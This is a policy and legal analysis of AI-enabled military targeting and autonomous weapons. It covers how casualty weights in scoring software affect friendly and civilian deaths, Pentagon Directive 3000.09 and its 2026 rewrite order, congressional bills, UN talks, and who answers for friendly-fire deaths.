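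Sari's harder case is a hypothetical system modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise targets from images. The system searches for several types of vehicle, ranks those it finds and tracks the one it selects until impact. It identifies targets by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant facts. If it could also adjust those features or its own confidence threshold, it would begin to change the legal judgement it was meant to apply.

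The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the stricter view that people should make all the legal judgements. It therefore requires the user to assess, at activation, every strike the weapon could make in its area and period of operation. Sari replies that this is impossible if the law requires a check of each individual target. On the ICRC's premise, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

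Sari would instead let machines do any part of verification that they can do well enough. Other things being equal, people must check a target if they can feasibly do so more reliably than a machine. If the delay from a human check would destroy the military advantage, the law might permit a capable machine to perform all four tasks. This fits the treaty's wording better than a check of imaginary targets at launch. But it makes legality depend on how well a system performs, and Sari does not claim that any existing system performs well enough.

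Proportionality raises the same problem, since nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing which target it is. Sari sees three ways to comply once the weapon has found one:

- The weapon sends its data to a person, who makes the judgement. This slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the judgement itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI lacks the contextual judgement for this.
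- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This demands less of the technology but rules out many attacks.

The law also covers how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed figure can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the harm a mistake would do.

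In the earlier example of a radar track heading for a ship, minimising expected deaths meant firing at a 0.7 per cent chance that the track was a missile. If the track might otherwise be a small civilian aircraft with two people aboard, the calculation would be the same, but firing at 0.7 per cent would fall far short of any of these standards. If it might otherwise be a friendly fighter, the Protocol sets no minimum probability. Friendly crews still benefit from checks meant for civilians. For example, NATO's final identification before a strike can use "identification friend or foe" equipment, which sends an aircraft a coded signal and checks for the correct reply.

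### Reviewing weapons that work together

Some of these questions should come up before a system enters service. Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by this article, but Pentagon policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

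Reviewers of an integrated targeting system first have to decide what the review covers. Sari treats an autonomous weapon as a weapon in law because it applies force itself, which a decision-support system does not. A state could therefore review each missile and leave out the software that chooses between them. But "means or method" is broader than "weapon", and there is a good case for including software that determines which missile hits which target.

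Reviewing the parts separately is not enough. Ten sensors and ten weapons make 100 possible pairings, without counting combinations of weapons that fire together. As in the earlier example of five shots, each weapon can stay within a casualty limit while the combined attack exceeds it. If the casualties were civilians, only a test of the whole network would reveal this. Reviewers would have to feed the network false tracks, outdated positions and broken connections, then measure the harm expected from complete plans.

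The review would also have to cover the network's settings. A network that is lawful at one confidence threshold may not be at another, so reviewers need to know who can change the threshold, and whether the software relaxes any limits when no plan satisfies them all. They would have to repeat the tests when a new weapon joined the network or engineers retrained its recognition software.

Even a thorough Article 36 review could approve a system that gives friendly soldiers a weight of zero, because the review tests a weapon against international law, and targeting law does not limit friendly losses. Protecting friendly troops therefore depends on the force's own safety testing.

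### Estimating civilian deaths

Before a strike, planners estimate the collateral damage. Under a method the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described in a 2012 instruction, they confirm the target and look for civilian buildings within the weapon's range of effects. If they find any, they check whether a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another angle of attack would spare the buildings. If a risk remains, they estimate casualties from the number of people who usually occupy such buildings and the share the weapon would probably kill or injure.

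Suppose an apartment block usually holds 40 people at night and 8 by day, and planners expect the weapon to kill a quarter of them. The estimate is 10 deaths at night and 2 by day. If a local commander can approve strikes with up to 5 expected deaths, only the night strike needs approval from someone more senior. The estimate can still be badly wrong, because it does not cover unexpected passers-by or weapon malfunctions.

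Requiring higher approval does not necessarily prevent a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, Michael Gordon reported in *The New York Times* that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all.

The approval threshold is also not the legal limit. Three expected deaths may be excessive if the target is minor, even though three is far below the threshold of 30. Software that rewards speed could add to the problem by favouring strikes just under the threshold, since these avoid the wait for approval.

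American forces have a separate procedure for friendly troops in close air support. A strike is "danger close" if it carries more than about a one in a thousand chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier. The ground commander must then accept the risk and give his or her initials over the radio. The initials record who accepted the risk, though they don't settle who deserves blame if a soldier dies. An integrated system that calculates the risk and selects the weapon would need an equivalent step, or there may be no such record.

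### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

Good estimates depend on people who study where civilians are and what went wrong in past strikes. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to expand this work, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. In May 2026 the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made progress until early 2025 but had not fully met any of the objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

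Slow hiring and weak oversight had already caused delays when two senior officials proposed large cuts in February 2025. Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work. Many specialists left or changed jobs, and the Army stopped funding a database of civilian-harm incidents. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, replied that the department was complying and did not need a new plan to ensure compliance.

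A former chief of harm assessments at the programme's main centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Current and former programme staff told ProPublica that the programme had shrunk by about 90 per cent before an apparent American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 students and staff. *The Washington Post* reported that the school was on a US target list and may have been mistaken for a military site, which would make this a mistaken loss and a failure of verification. The Pentagon was still investigating in July. The programme staff said nobody could know whether a larger team would have prevented the deaths.

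The inspector general found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had not standardised how confident commanders must be before they treat a target as positively identified. Two commands could therefore use the same targeting software with different thresholds. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had called only for common terminology. Officials in the Joint Staff and the combatant commands also warned that the cuts would put American personnel at greater risk and reduce awareness of the battlefield.

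### Whose lives count for more

Since the law leaves "excessive" and "feasible" to judgement, armies have to decide how much danger their soldiers should accept to spare civilians. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin ranked a state's duties to different groups, placing its own soldiers above civilians who live near terrorists in areas the state does not control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a strong reason to endanger him. They blamed terrorists who fight from among civilians for the resulting harm.

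The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer objected in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009) that this ranking weakens the distinction between civilians and combatants, on which all limits in war depend. They imagined Hezbollah fighters seizing an Israeli kibbutz and mixing with its civilians, who are Israelis in one version and Lebanese villagers in another. They think the army should take the same care in both. In their view, soldiers need not accept unlimited danger, but they must take some risks to show that they are really trying not to kill civilians.

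The two sides disagree about how far a state's special duty to its own citizens extends. Most people would agree a state may spend more on protecting them than on protecting foreigners. It is harder to justify moving danger from its soldiers onto foreign civilians, who did not choose to fight and may have no way to leave.

Sari notes that attackers may consider the risk to their own forces when they decide how much verification is feasible. Australia and New Zealand declared on ratifying Additional Protocol I that "military advantage" includes the security of the attacking forces. Attackers must still minimise civilian harm, but no treaty sets how many civilian deaths they may accept to save one soldier.

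A scoring formula needs one weight for civilian deaths and another for soldiers' deaths. Suppose a launcher worth 100 points stands in a village, and planners can bomb it or send soldiers to destroy it. Either plan has a 0.9 probability of success, so each has an expected gain of 90 points. The formula then subtracts the civilian weight for each expected civilian death and the soldier weight for each expected soldier's death.

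| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Expected soldier deaths | Score if both weights are 10 | Score if civilians weigh 10 and soldiers 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 4 | 0 | 50 | **50** |
| Ground raid | 1 | 1.5 | **65** | 35 |

The raid spares three civilians but loses 1.5 more soldiers than the air strike, so the software recommends the air strike if it weights a soldier more than twice as heavily as a civilian. Neither Kasher and Yadlin nor Margalit and Walzer propose such a ratio. An engineer who enters weights of 10 and 30 has chosen one, and the officer who sees "air strike" at the top of the list may not know that. Giving everybody the same weight is also a choice of ratio, because it treats a soldier and a civilian as equal.

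The air strike would still have to pass the proportionality test, whatever its score. Planners who count the soldiers' safety as part of the strike's military advantage should not also add it to the strike's score. The formula has already subtracted the soldiers' expected deaths from the raid's score, so adding their safety to the strike's score would count the same lives twice.

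## What the rules on human control require

Targeting law does not limit friendly losses, so any limit has to come from other rules, such as those on human control of weapons. The most detailed American rule on such control is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012 and whose latest public version took effect in January 2023. That version does not require a person to approve every shot, and it never mentions friendly forces by name.

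### What "human judgment" means

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must ensure that both kinds let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reads it to mean that people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it by hand (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). For example, someone might assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon there, after which it can operate by itself.

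A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is true only if deciding to switch the weapon on counts as being in the loop. The directive explains how officials may approve autonomous weapons, which by definition need no further human action once activated. According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe that the directive bans certain kinds of weapon.

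The directive also requires the armed services to test weapons under realistic conditions, train operators and give them controls they can understand. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request more input from the operator. If an operator sends a weapon to search a valley for rocket launchers for 20 minutes, it may not move into the next valley or keep searching for an hour. But if a friendly patrol drives into the valley after ten minutes, the weapon can stay within both limits and still endanger the patrol.

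The directive repeats a principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, that its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. This makes everyone from the programme office to the operator responsible, but does not specify how much responsibility each person bears or what should happen to someone who fails to meet it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to several concerns about autonomous weapons, including accountability.

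### The senior review and its exceptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before development, the reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". A friendly soldier near a launcher is a non-target, so this is the closest the directive comes to a rule on accepted friendly losses. A designer who gave friendly casualties a weight of zero would struggle to show that the system accounted for that risk. But the directive sets no minimum weight or maximum risk, so a very low weight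 might pass if it matched what commanders wanted.

Four kinds of system do not need the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on them against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

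The exemption for defending people covers many of the situations in which a friendly aircraft is most at risk. It appears to cover a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode protecting an air base from missiles, and a networked defence whose launcher is far from the base it protects. The exemption exists because a crew facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond. Operators must be able to stop an exempt system before it does "unacceptable levels of damage". Stopping it may limit repeated mistaken shots, but a single interceptor can kill a pilot. Exempt weapons still need testing, training and a legal review.

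In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not remove the separate requirements for human judgment and testing. Under a law for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver, naming the system and giving the reason and expected duration. Until the end of 2029, another law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directive, which it can rewrite. But as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, the laws require disclosure and do not forbid any weapon.

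It is unclear how often the review has been used. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through it by 2019. Breaking Defense (2023) said this could be because no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or because any that did had received a waiver. By June 2026, the Pentagon had still disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because it put friendly troops at too much risk.

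### Whether an accepted loss is an "unintended engagement"

One stated purpose of the directive is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of unintended engagements. It defines these as the use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of American operations. The definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when its members may fire) and the commander's intent permit.

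If a system mistakes a friendly fighter for a missile and attacks it, the attack fits this definition, since no commander meant to attack a friendly aircraft. An accepted loss is harder to classify. In the warship example, the crew knowingly put a friendly fighter at risk, but nobody meant to target it, so on a literal reading its loss is also an unintended engagement.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement specifies "unacceptable" collateral damage, which implies that side effects within the commander's intent don't count. If every accidental hit on a bystander counted, the drafters would have had no reason to include the word "unacceptable". However, "collateral damage" usually refers to civilians, so this part of the definition may not apply to a fighter at all. The directive does not define "collateral damage", so both readings are possible.

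The directive's definition of failure supports the narrower reading. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not seeking the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive also defines a failure as an inability to perform "as intended or designed", so software that sacrifices a friendly squad because its settings favour destroying the launcher has not failed in this sense.

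On the narrower reading, whether a friendly death counts as an unintended engagement depends on the risk the commander agreed to. In the launcher example, doubling the target's value made the algorithm add the rockets, which raised expected friendly casualties from 0.05 to 0.45. If the commander had agreed only to the lower risk, a soldier's death from the rockets would go beyond the commander's intent and count as an unintended engagement. It probably would not count as one if the commander had approved the higher risk. An investigator would need a record of what the commander knew and approved to tell the two cases apart.

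### Software that only recommends

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and it relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system". Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use software to find targets, point them out to an operator, rank targets the operator has selected or time the shot. Recommendation software built into a missile battery is therefore covered. The directive is less certain to cover Maven, which can serve many weapons without being part of any of them. The case for covering it is stronger where the software sends an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as Palantir's representatives described.

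In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

Even if the directive covers a recommendation system, whether the system needs senior review depends mainly on who selects the target. Suppose an officer selects the launcher as the target and the software selects rockets to attack it. Because the officer chose the target, the system is semi-autonomous and skips the senior review, where reviewers would have asked about risks to non-targets. Yet the software's choice of weapon raised the danger to the squad.

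The requirement for human judgment still applies in that case, and an officer who must approve the strike could reject the rockets. In practice, a hurried officer might not notice the danger.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The update must "respect the chain of command" and follow the memorandum's general policy that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" here means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. A system could meet that standard without anyone approving its shots in advance.

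Under the memorandum's "Accountability" clause, commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations". The preceding sentences concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. They do not mention friendly or civilian casualties, so the clause does not settle who is responsible for deaths.

The memorandum's opening expresses the hope that AI will help protect American troops. A later clause, also meant to protect them, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That clause is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on its models, but it does not protect a pilot from a friendly missile. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against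 the government or its staff, so a dead pilot's family could not sue for a breach of it.

No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished one or what it changes. Members of Congress may know more, because a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

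The Pentagon is going ahead with the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The internal memo that Vincent obtained sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The command could therefore start work before the public learns which rules its weapons must meet.

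Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 gives some idea of the priorities behind the rewrite. Basumallik and colleagues report that it directs the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means that software does what its users want. This instruction concerns AI adoption in general, and the memo does not specify how many soldiers' deaths are acceptable. Still, an official who follows it has a reason to field a system before knowing all its errors.

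Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it uses. Armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own side by mistake. But reliability protects less against losses the system accepts, because a perfectly reliable system will still sacrifice the squad if its settings favour that.

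### A senator's question about friendly fire

In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Marine Corps veteran, asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire against American service members (Gallego, 2026). He asked about autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The last category includes software like Maven, whether or not the directive covers it.

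Gallego also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. His letter does not address who sets casualty weights or who may accept a friendly death to accomplish a mission, and most of its examples would be mistaken losses.

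He asked for answers by 26 June and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter. The Pentagon official who made the "in the loop" claim did tell NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". That statement is about whom to hold responsible after a strike, not how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire. Because it concerns lawful use, it may not cover a friendly death that breaks no law.

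### The bills before Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed to put much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Systems would need human supervision, a way to stop an attack and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the systems work against realistic opponents, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

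The draft also requires systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". After a friendly death, these records could help investigators tell a mistaken loss from an accepted one. If they showed that the software had labelled a fighter as a missile, the loss was a mistake. But if the software had the fighter's correct position and recommended the shot anyway, investigators could ask who had chosen the settings. A narrow reading of "target selection" would, however, leave out the choice of weapon. In the launcher example, the records would then show why the launcher was a target but not why the software chose rockets over the drone. To explain that choice, they would need to include the rejected plans, the casualty weight and the name of whoever last changed that weight.

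A planned database of incidents has a similar weakness. It would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A death that resulted from a system working as its designers intended might fit none of these categories.

Several members of Congress, including Senator Adam Schiff of California, introduced bills on military AI at about the same time. The committee took most of its text from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Schiff's bill is therefore a separate proposal, and the record-keeping duty in the committee's draft does not depend on it.

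The House committee's version of the defence bill tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the decisions to the department. Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions. The bill was still unsettled on 3 December 2026, when *The Washington Sun* reported that lawmakers were considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports. None of these provisions is binding until a final version becomes law.

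### International talks and the Red Cross proposals

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, supporters of new rules hoped to begin negotiating a binding treaty.

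They did not succeed. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) recounts that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an expert group will keep drafting until 2028, and whether the text should be binding depends on the group's recommendations.

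Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Drafting can continue, but the talks have so far added no binding rule to ordinary targeting law. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human operation. A treaty with that scope could leave out software that recommends a dangerous plan to a person who then approves it.

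The ICRC has proposed the best-known set of limits. Since 2021 it has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, as well as those that target people. For all others, it wants four kinds of restriction:

- They should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles.
- Users should limit how long they operate, over what area and on what scale.
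- Users should deploy them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- People should supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

These recommendations bind only states that adopt them. Some would protect friendly troops as a side effect. For example, if a weapon were limited to searching one valley for 20 minutes, a commander could keep patrols out of the valley during that time. But the proposals include a rule against using a weapon near civilians and no similar rule for friendly troops. The ban on targeting people might not protect a friendly pilot either, because an air-defence weapon targets the aircraft, which is military by nature.

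## The view that the commander is responsible

Pentagon policy keeps people responsible for what AI systems do, and NSPM-11's accountability clause makes commanders answerable for certain duties. Neither gives a reason why a commander should answer for a choice that software made. The usual argument is that the commander had the power to prevent the loss. Whoever orders the use of a weapon knows that it carries some risk, and could have chosen another weapon, asked for more information or held fire. On this view, the commander is responsible whether a faulty fuse, a tired gunner or an algorithm caused the death.

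Officers already answer for weapons whose workings they could not explain. An infantry captain who calls for artillery fire near a friendly platoon needs to know how far shells tend to stray, which testing can establish, but not the chemistry of the propellant. If a shell strays within that distance and kills a soldier, not knowing the chemistry does not excuse the captain. By the same reasoning, a commander needs to know an algorithm's measured risk but not its code.

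A further, practical argument is that commanders who expect to answer for friendly deaths have a reason to ask for test results, tell neighbouring units where a system will operate and switch it off when those units move. They would have less reason to take these precautions if only the software were blamed.

### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Critics of autonomous weapons object that no human will be guilty of some of the deaths these weapons cause. Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this is already true of some deaths caused by human soldiers. Heller is a professor of international law in Copenhagen and advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes.

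Heller argues that people decide what an autonomous weapon will attack when they write its targeting rules, before they switch it on. The weapon applies those rules and does not decide anything in the way a soldier does. The people who wrote them made their decision before the battle, when they had time to think. They are guilty of a war crime if they intended the weapon to commit one or knew that it almost certainly would. Customary international law sometimes also covers recklessness, which for Heller means going ahead while aware that a crime could result.

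Some critics worry that so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon's actions that each can blame another. Heller answers that it is enough for one of them to be guilty. Suppose a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police officers. The military officer who activated it may not have known about this weakness, while the programmer who tested its object recognition did. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. Someone would be held responsible, but it would be the programmer, so the argument gives little support to the view that the commander is responsible.

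Heller concedes that no one is criminally responsible when a weapon errs in a way nobody foresaw. But a soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, is not guilty of a war crime either, even if the belief was grossly negligent. Nor is the operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks critics would have to show that machines make such errors more often than people do.

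The comparison works well for a single mistaken shot but less well for a network, where one false identification can reach every battery or the same flaw can recur wherever forces install the software. Counting errors would not be enough, because one error could cause many deaths.

### Signing for the risk to friendly troops

Accepted losses are better compared to the danger-close procedure, which already records who accepts a risk to friendly troops. The procedure is used in close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), which was followed by a newer edition in 2019, makes the ground commander whom the aircraft are supporting responsible for the weapons used.

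Planners calculate the distance from the target at which a friendly soldier's risk of incapacitation falls to the threshold of one in a thousand. Army tables of these distances are based on a soldier lying flat in winter clothing and a helmet. A soldier counts as incapacitated if he is physically unable to function in an assault within five minutes of the attack. Terrain, buildings and the angle of attack can raise or lower the real risk considerably.

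For a strike inside danger-close distance, a controller, usually on the ground, passes the commander's initials to the pilot, who must repeat the warning back. The commander must sign for any strike inside this distance, but the rule does not limit how much risk the commander may accept. A commander whose unit is about to be overrun might reasonably accept a risk far higher than one in a thousand.

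Both options in the rocket-launcher example exceed the threshold. If the friendly troops are a squad of eight who share the danger equally, the rockets' 0.40 expected casualties mean a 5 per cent risk for each soldier, which is 50 times the threshold. The drone's 0.05 expected casualties mean a risk about six times the threshold. A ground commander would have to initial either plan, but an assignment algorithm could recommend either one without anybody having to accept the risk.

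Heller's comparison does not apply to accepted losses. When a human soldier makes an honest mistake, there may be nobody to punish, so using a machine instead changes little. But when forces knowingly endanger their own troops in a danger-close strike, a named officer accepts the risk. Software that accepted the same risk without an officer's signature would create a gap in responsibility that the existing procedure was designed to avoid.

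Under the manual, the ground commander, not the aircrew, is responsible for the result, provided that the aircrew have passed on all relevant information and have the correct target. If a pilot saw a friendly truck drive into the blast area and kept quiet, the commander's initials would not make the commander responsible for hitting it. Software that takes over part of the aircrew's job would likewise have to report its casualty estimate before the commander could fairly take responsibility.

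### The Hannibal procedure

According to The Siasat Daily's *UN report accuses Israeli army of killing 14 own citizens*, Israel's army introduced the Hannibal procedure in 1986 to stop enemies from capturing its soldiers, even if that meant killing Israeli soldiers and civilians, and revoked it in 2016.

This was an instruction to soldiers, but two numbers in a scoring formula could have the same effect. Suppose the formula gives a soldier's capture a penalty of 50 points and a soldier's death a penalty of 30. One shot would certainly stop the captors' car, with a 60 per cent chance of killing the captive. The expected penalty is 18 points for shooting and 50 for letting the car go, so the software recommends the shot. It would do so even if the captive were certain to die. If the penalty for a death were 100 points, the expected penalty for shooting would be 60, and the software would recommend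 letting the car go.

The UN Commission of Inquiry (2024) investigated the attack on southern Israel by Hamas and other armed groups on 7 October 2023, and Israel's response. According to the Siasat Daily, the commission found that an Israeli tank crew admitted using the procedure when they fired at a vehicle they believed was carrying captured soldiers.

The commission concluded that Israeli forces had probably also applied the procedure in at least two other cases. In passages quoted by Middle East Eye, it found that helicopter fire killed a woman whom militants were taking from Nir Oz to Gaza, and that tank fire killed "some or all" of 13 civilian hostages in a house in Be'eri. The two cases therefore account for at most 14 deaths, although UN News (2024) gives the total as "at least 14". Because these victims were civilians, their lives counted under targeting law in a way that a captured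 soldier's would not have.

It is unclear whether the army has disciplined anyone for using the procedure that day. Sheen and Abunimah (2024), writing for the pro-Palestinian site The Electronic Intifada, report that the army's own inquiry into Be'eri praised the general who ordered the tank fire. They call the inquiry a cover-up and point out that one of the people who wrote it had fought in the battle.

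An inquiry can properly clear a commander if the risk was justified, but a colleague from the same battle is not in a good position to judge whether it was. At Be'eri, no algorithm made it unclear who had given the order, but knowing which commander accepted a risk does not ensure that anyone independent will examine the decision.

### Why command responsibility does not apply

In law, command responsibility means only a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, military commanders are liable for this failure if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing such crimes or were about to. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

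Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a war crime, and a friendly death caused by software ordinarily involves neither. Software is not legally a subordinate because it cannot commit a crime or be punished, and Heller reports that nearly all scholars accept this. Friendly fire is not ordinarily a war crime, so even if a human operator had chosen the same rockets and killed the same soldiers, the operator's commander would usually have had no war crime to prevent or punish.

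The doctrine is more useful when the victims are civilians. If an operator commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, the operator's commander can be liable in the usual way. Prosecutors do not have to name the operator. In the case of Naser Orić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors can identify the culprits just by showing that they belonged to a unit under the commander's control. Heller thinks the same reasoning could make a contractor's managers liable for crimes by its programmers.

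A commander who knew that staff had given civilian deaths a weight of zero, and let them launch criminal attacks on that basis, could therefore be prosecuted. The commander would not be liable under this doctrine if the staff had instead given their own soldiers' deaths a weight of zero.

### What military law can punish

A country's own military law can still make a friendly-fire death an offence. American authorities have brought charges of dereliction of duty, negligent homicide and involuntary manslaughter. To prove dereliction, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out, but they don't have to show that anyone died. Because negligence can be enough, military law covers some honest but careless mistakes that are not war crimes.

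Many cases never go to trial. A commander can impose nonjudicial punishment, such as a reprimand and loss of pay, or issue an administrative letter of reprimand, admonition or counselling. The armed forces can also remove an officer from command.

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where the United States and its allies had banned Iraqi flights. All 26 people aboard died. They were 15 Americans, six British, French and Turkish officers, and five Kurdish workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. AWACS Officer Faces Court-Martial*.

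GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes the errors. The crew of an AWACS, a radar plane controlling aircraft in the area, knew the Black Hawks were there, but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots tried to identify the helicopters electronically, failed, and twice told the AWACS crew, who did not warn them. Each pilot then made one pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him.

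The Air Force's accident board found that this chain of events began when the task force failed to give its units clear guidance. It also found that the operation had not integrated Army helicopter flights with Air Force operations. Officials later told GAO that the helicopters had posed no threat and the pilots had no need to hurry.

Military authorities investigated 14 officers. The Moscow Times reported that the wingman, May, faced 26 counts of negligent homicide and two of dereliction until the Air Force dismissed the charges, saying he had "followed proper procedures" in leaving the decision to his lead pilot. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the Air Force had also dropped charges against the lead pilot and four of the AWACS crew.

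Only Captain Jim Wang, who headed the AWACS crew, was court-martialed, on three counts of dereliction. His lawyer called him a scapegoat for a failure of the whole air traffic control system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Air Force Captain Free Of Friendly Fire Charges*. Wang could have spent nine months in prison, but a military jury acquitted him in June 1995, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

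Of the other officers, ten received letters, one of them as nonjudicial punishment, and three faced no action. The task force's commander received a letter of admonition, which is milder than the reprimands both pilots got, and moved to a post without command. The armed forces also made hundreds of changes, such as listing Black Hawk flight times in the daily orders for aircrews.

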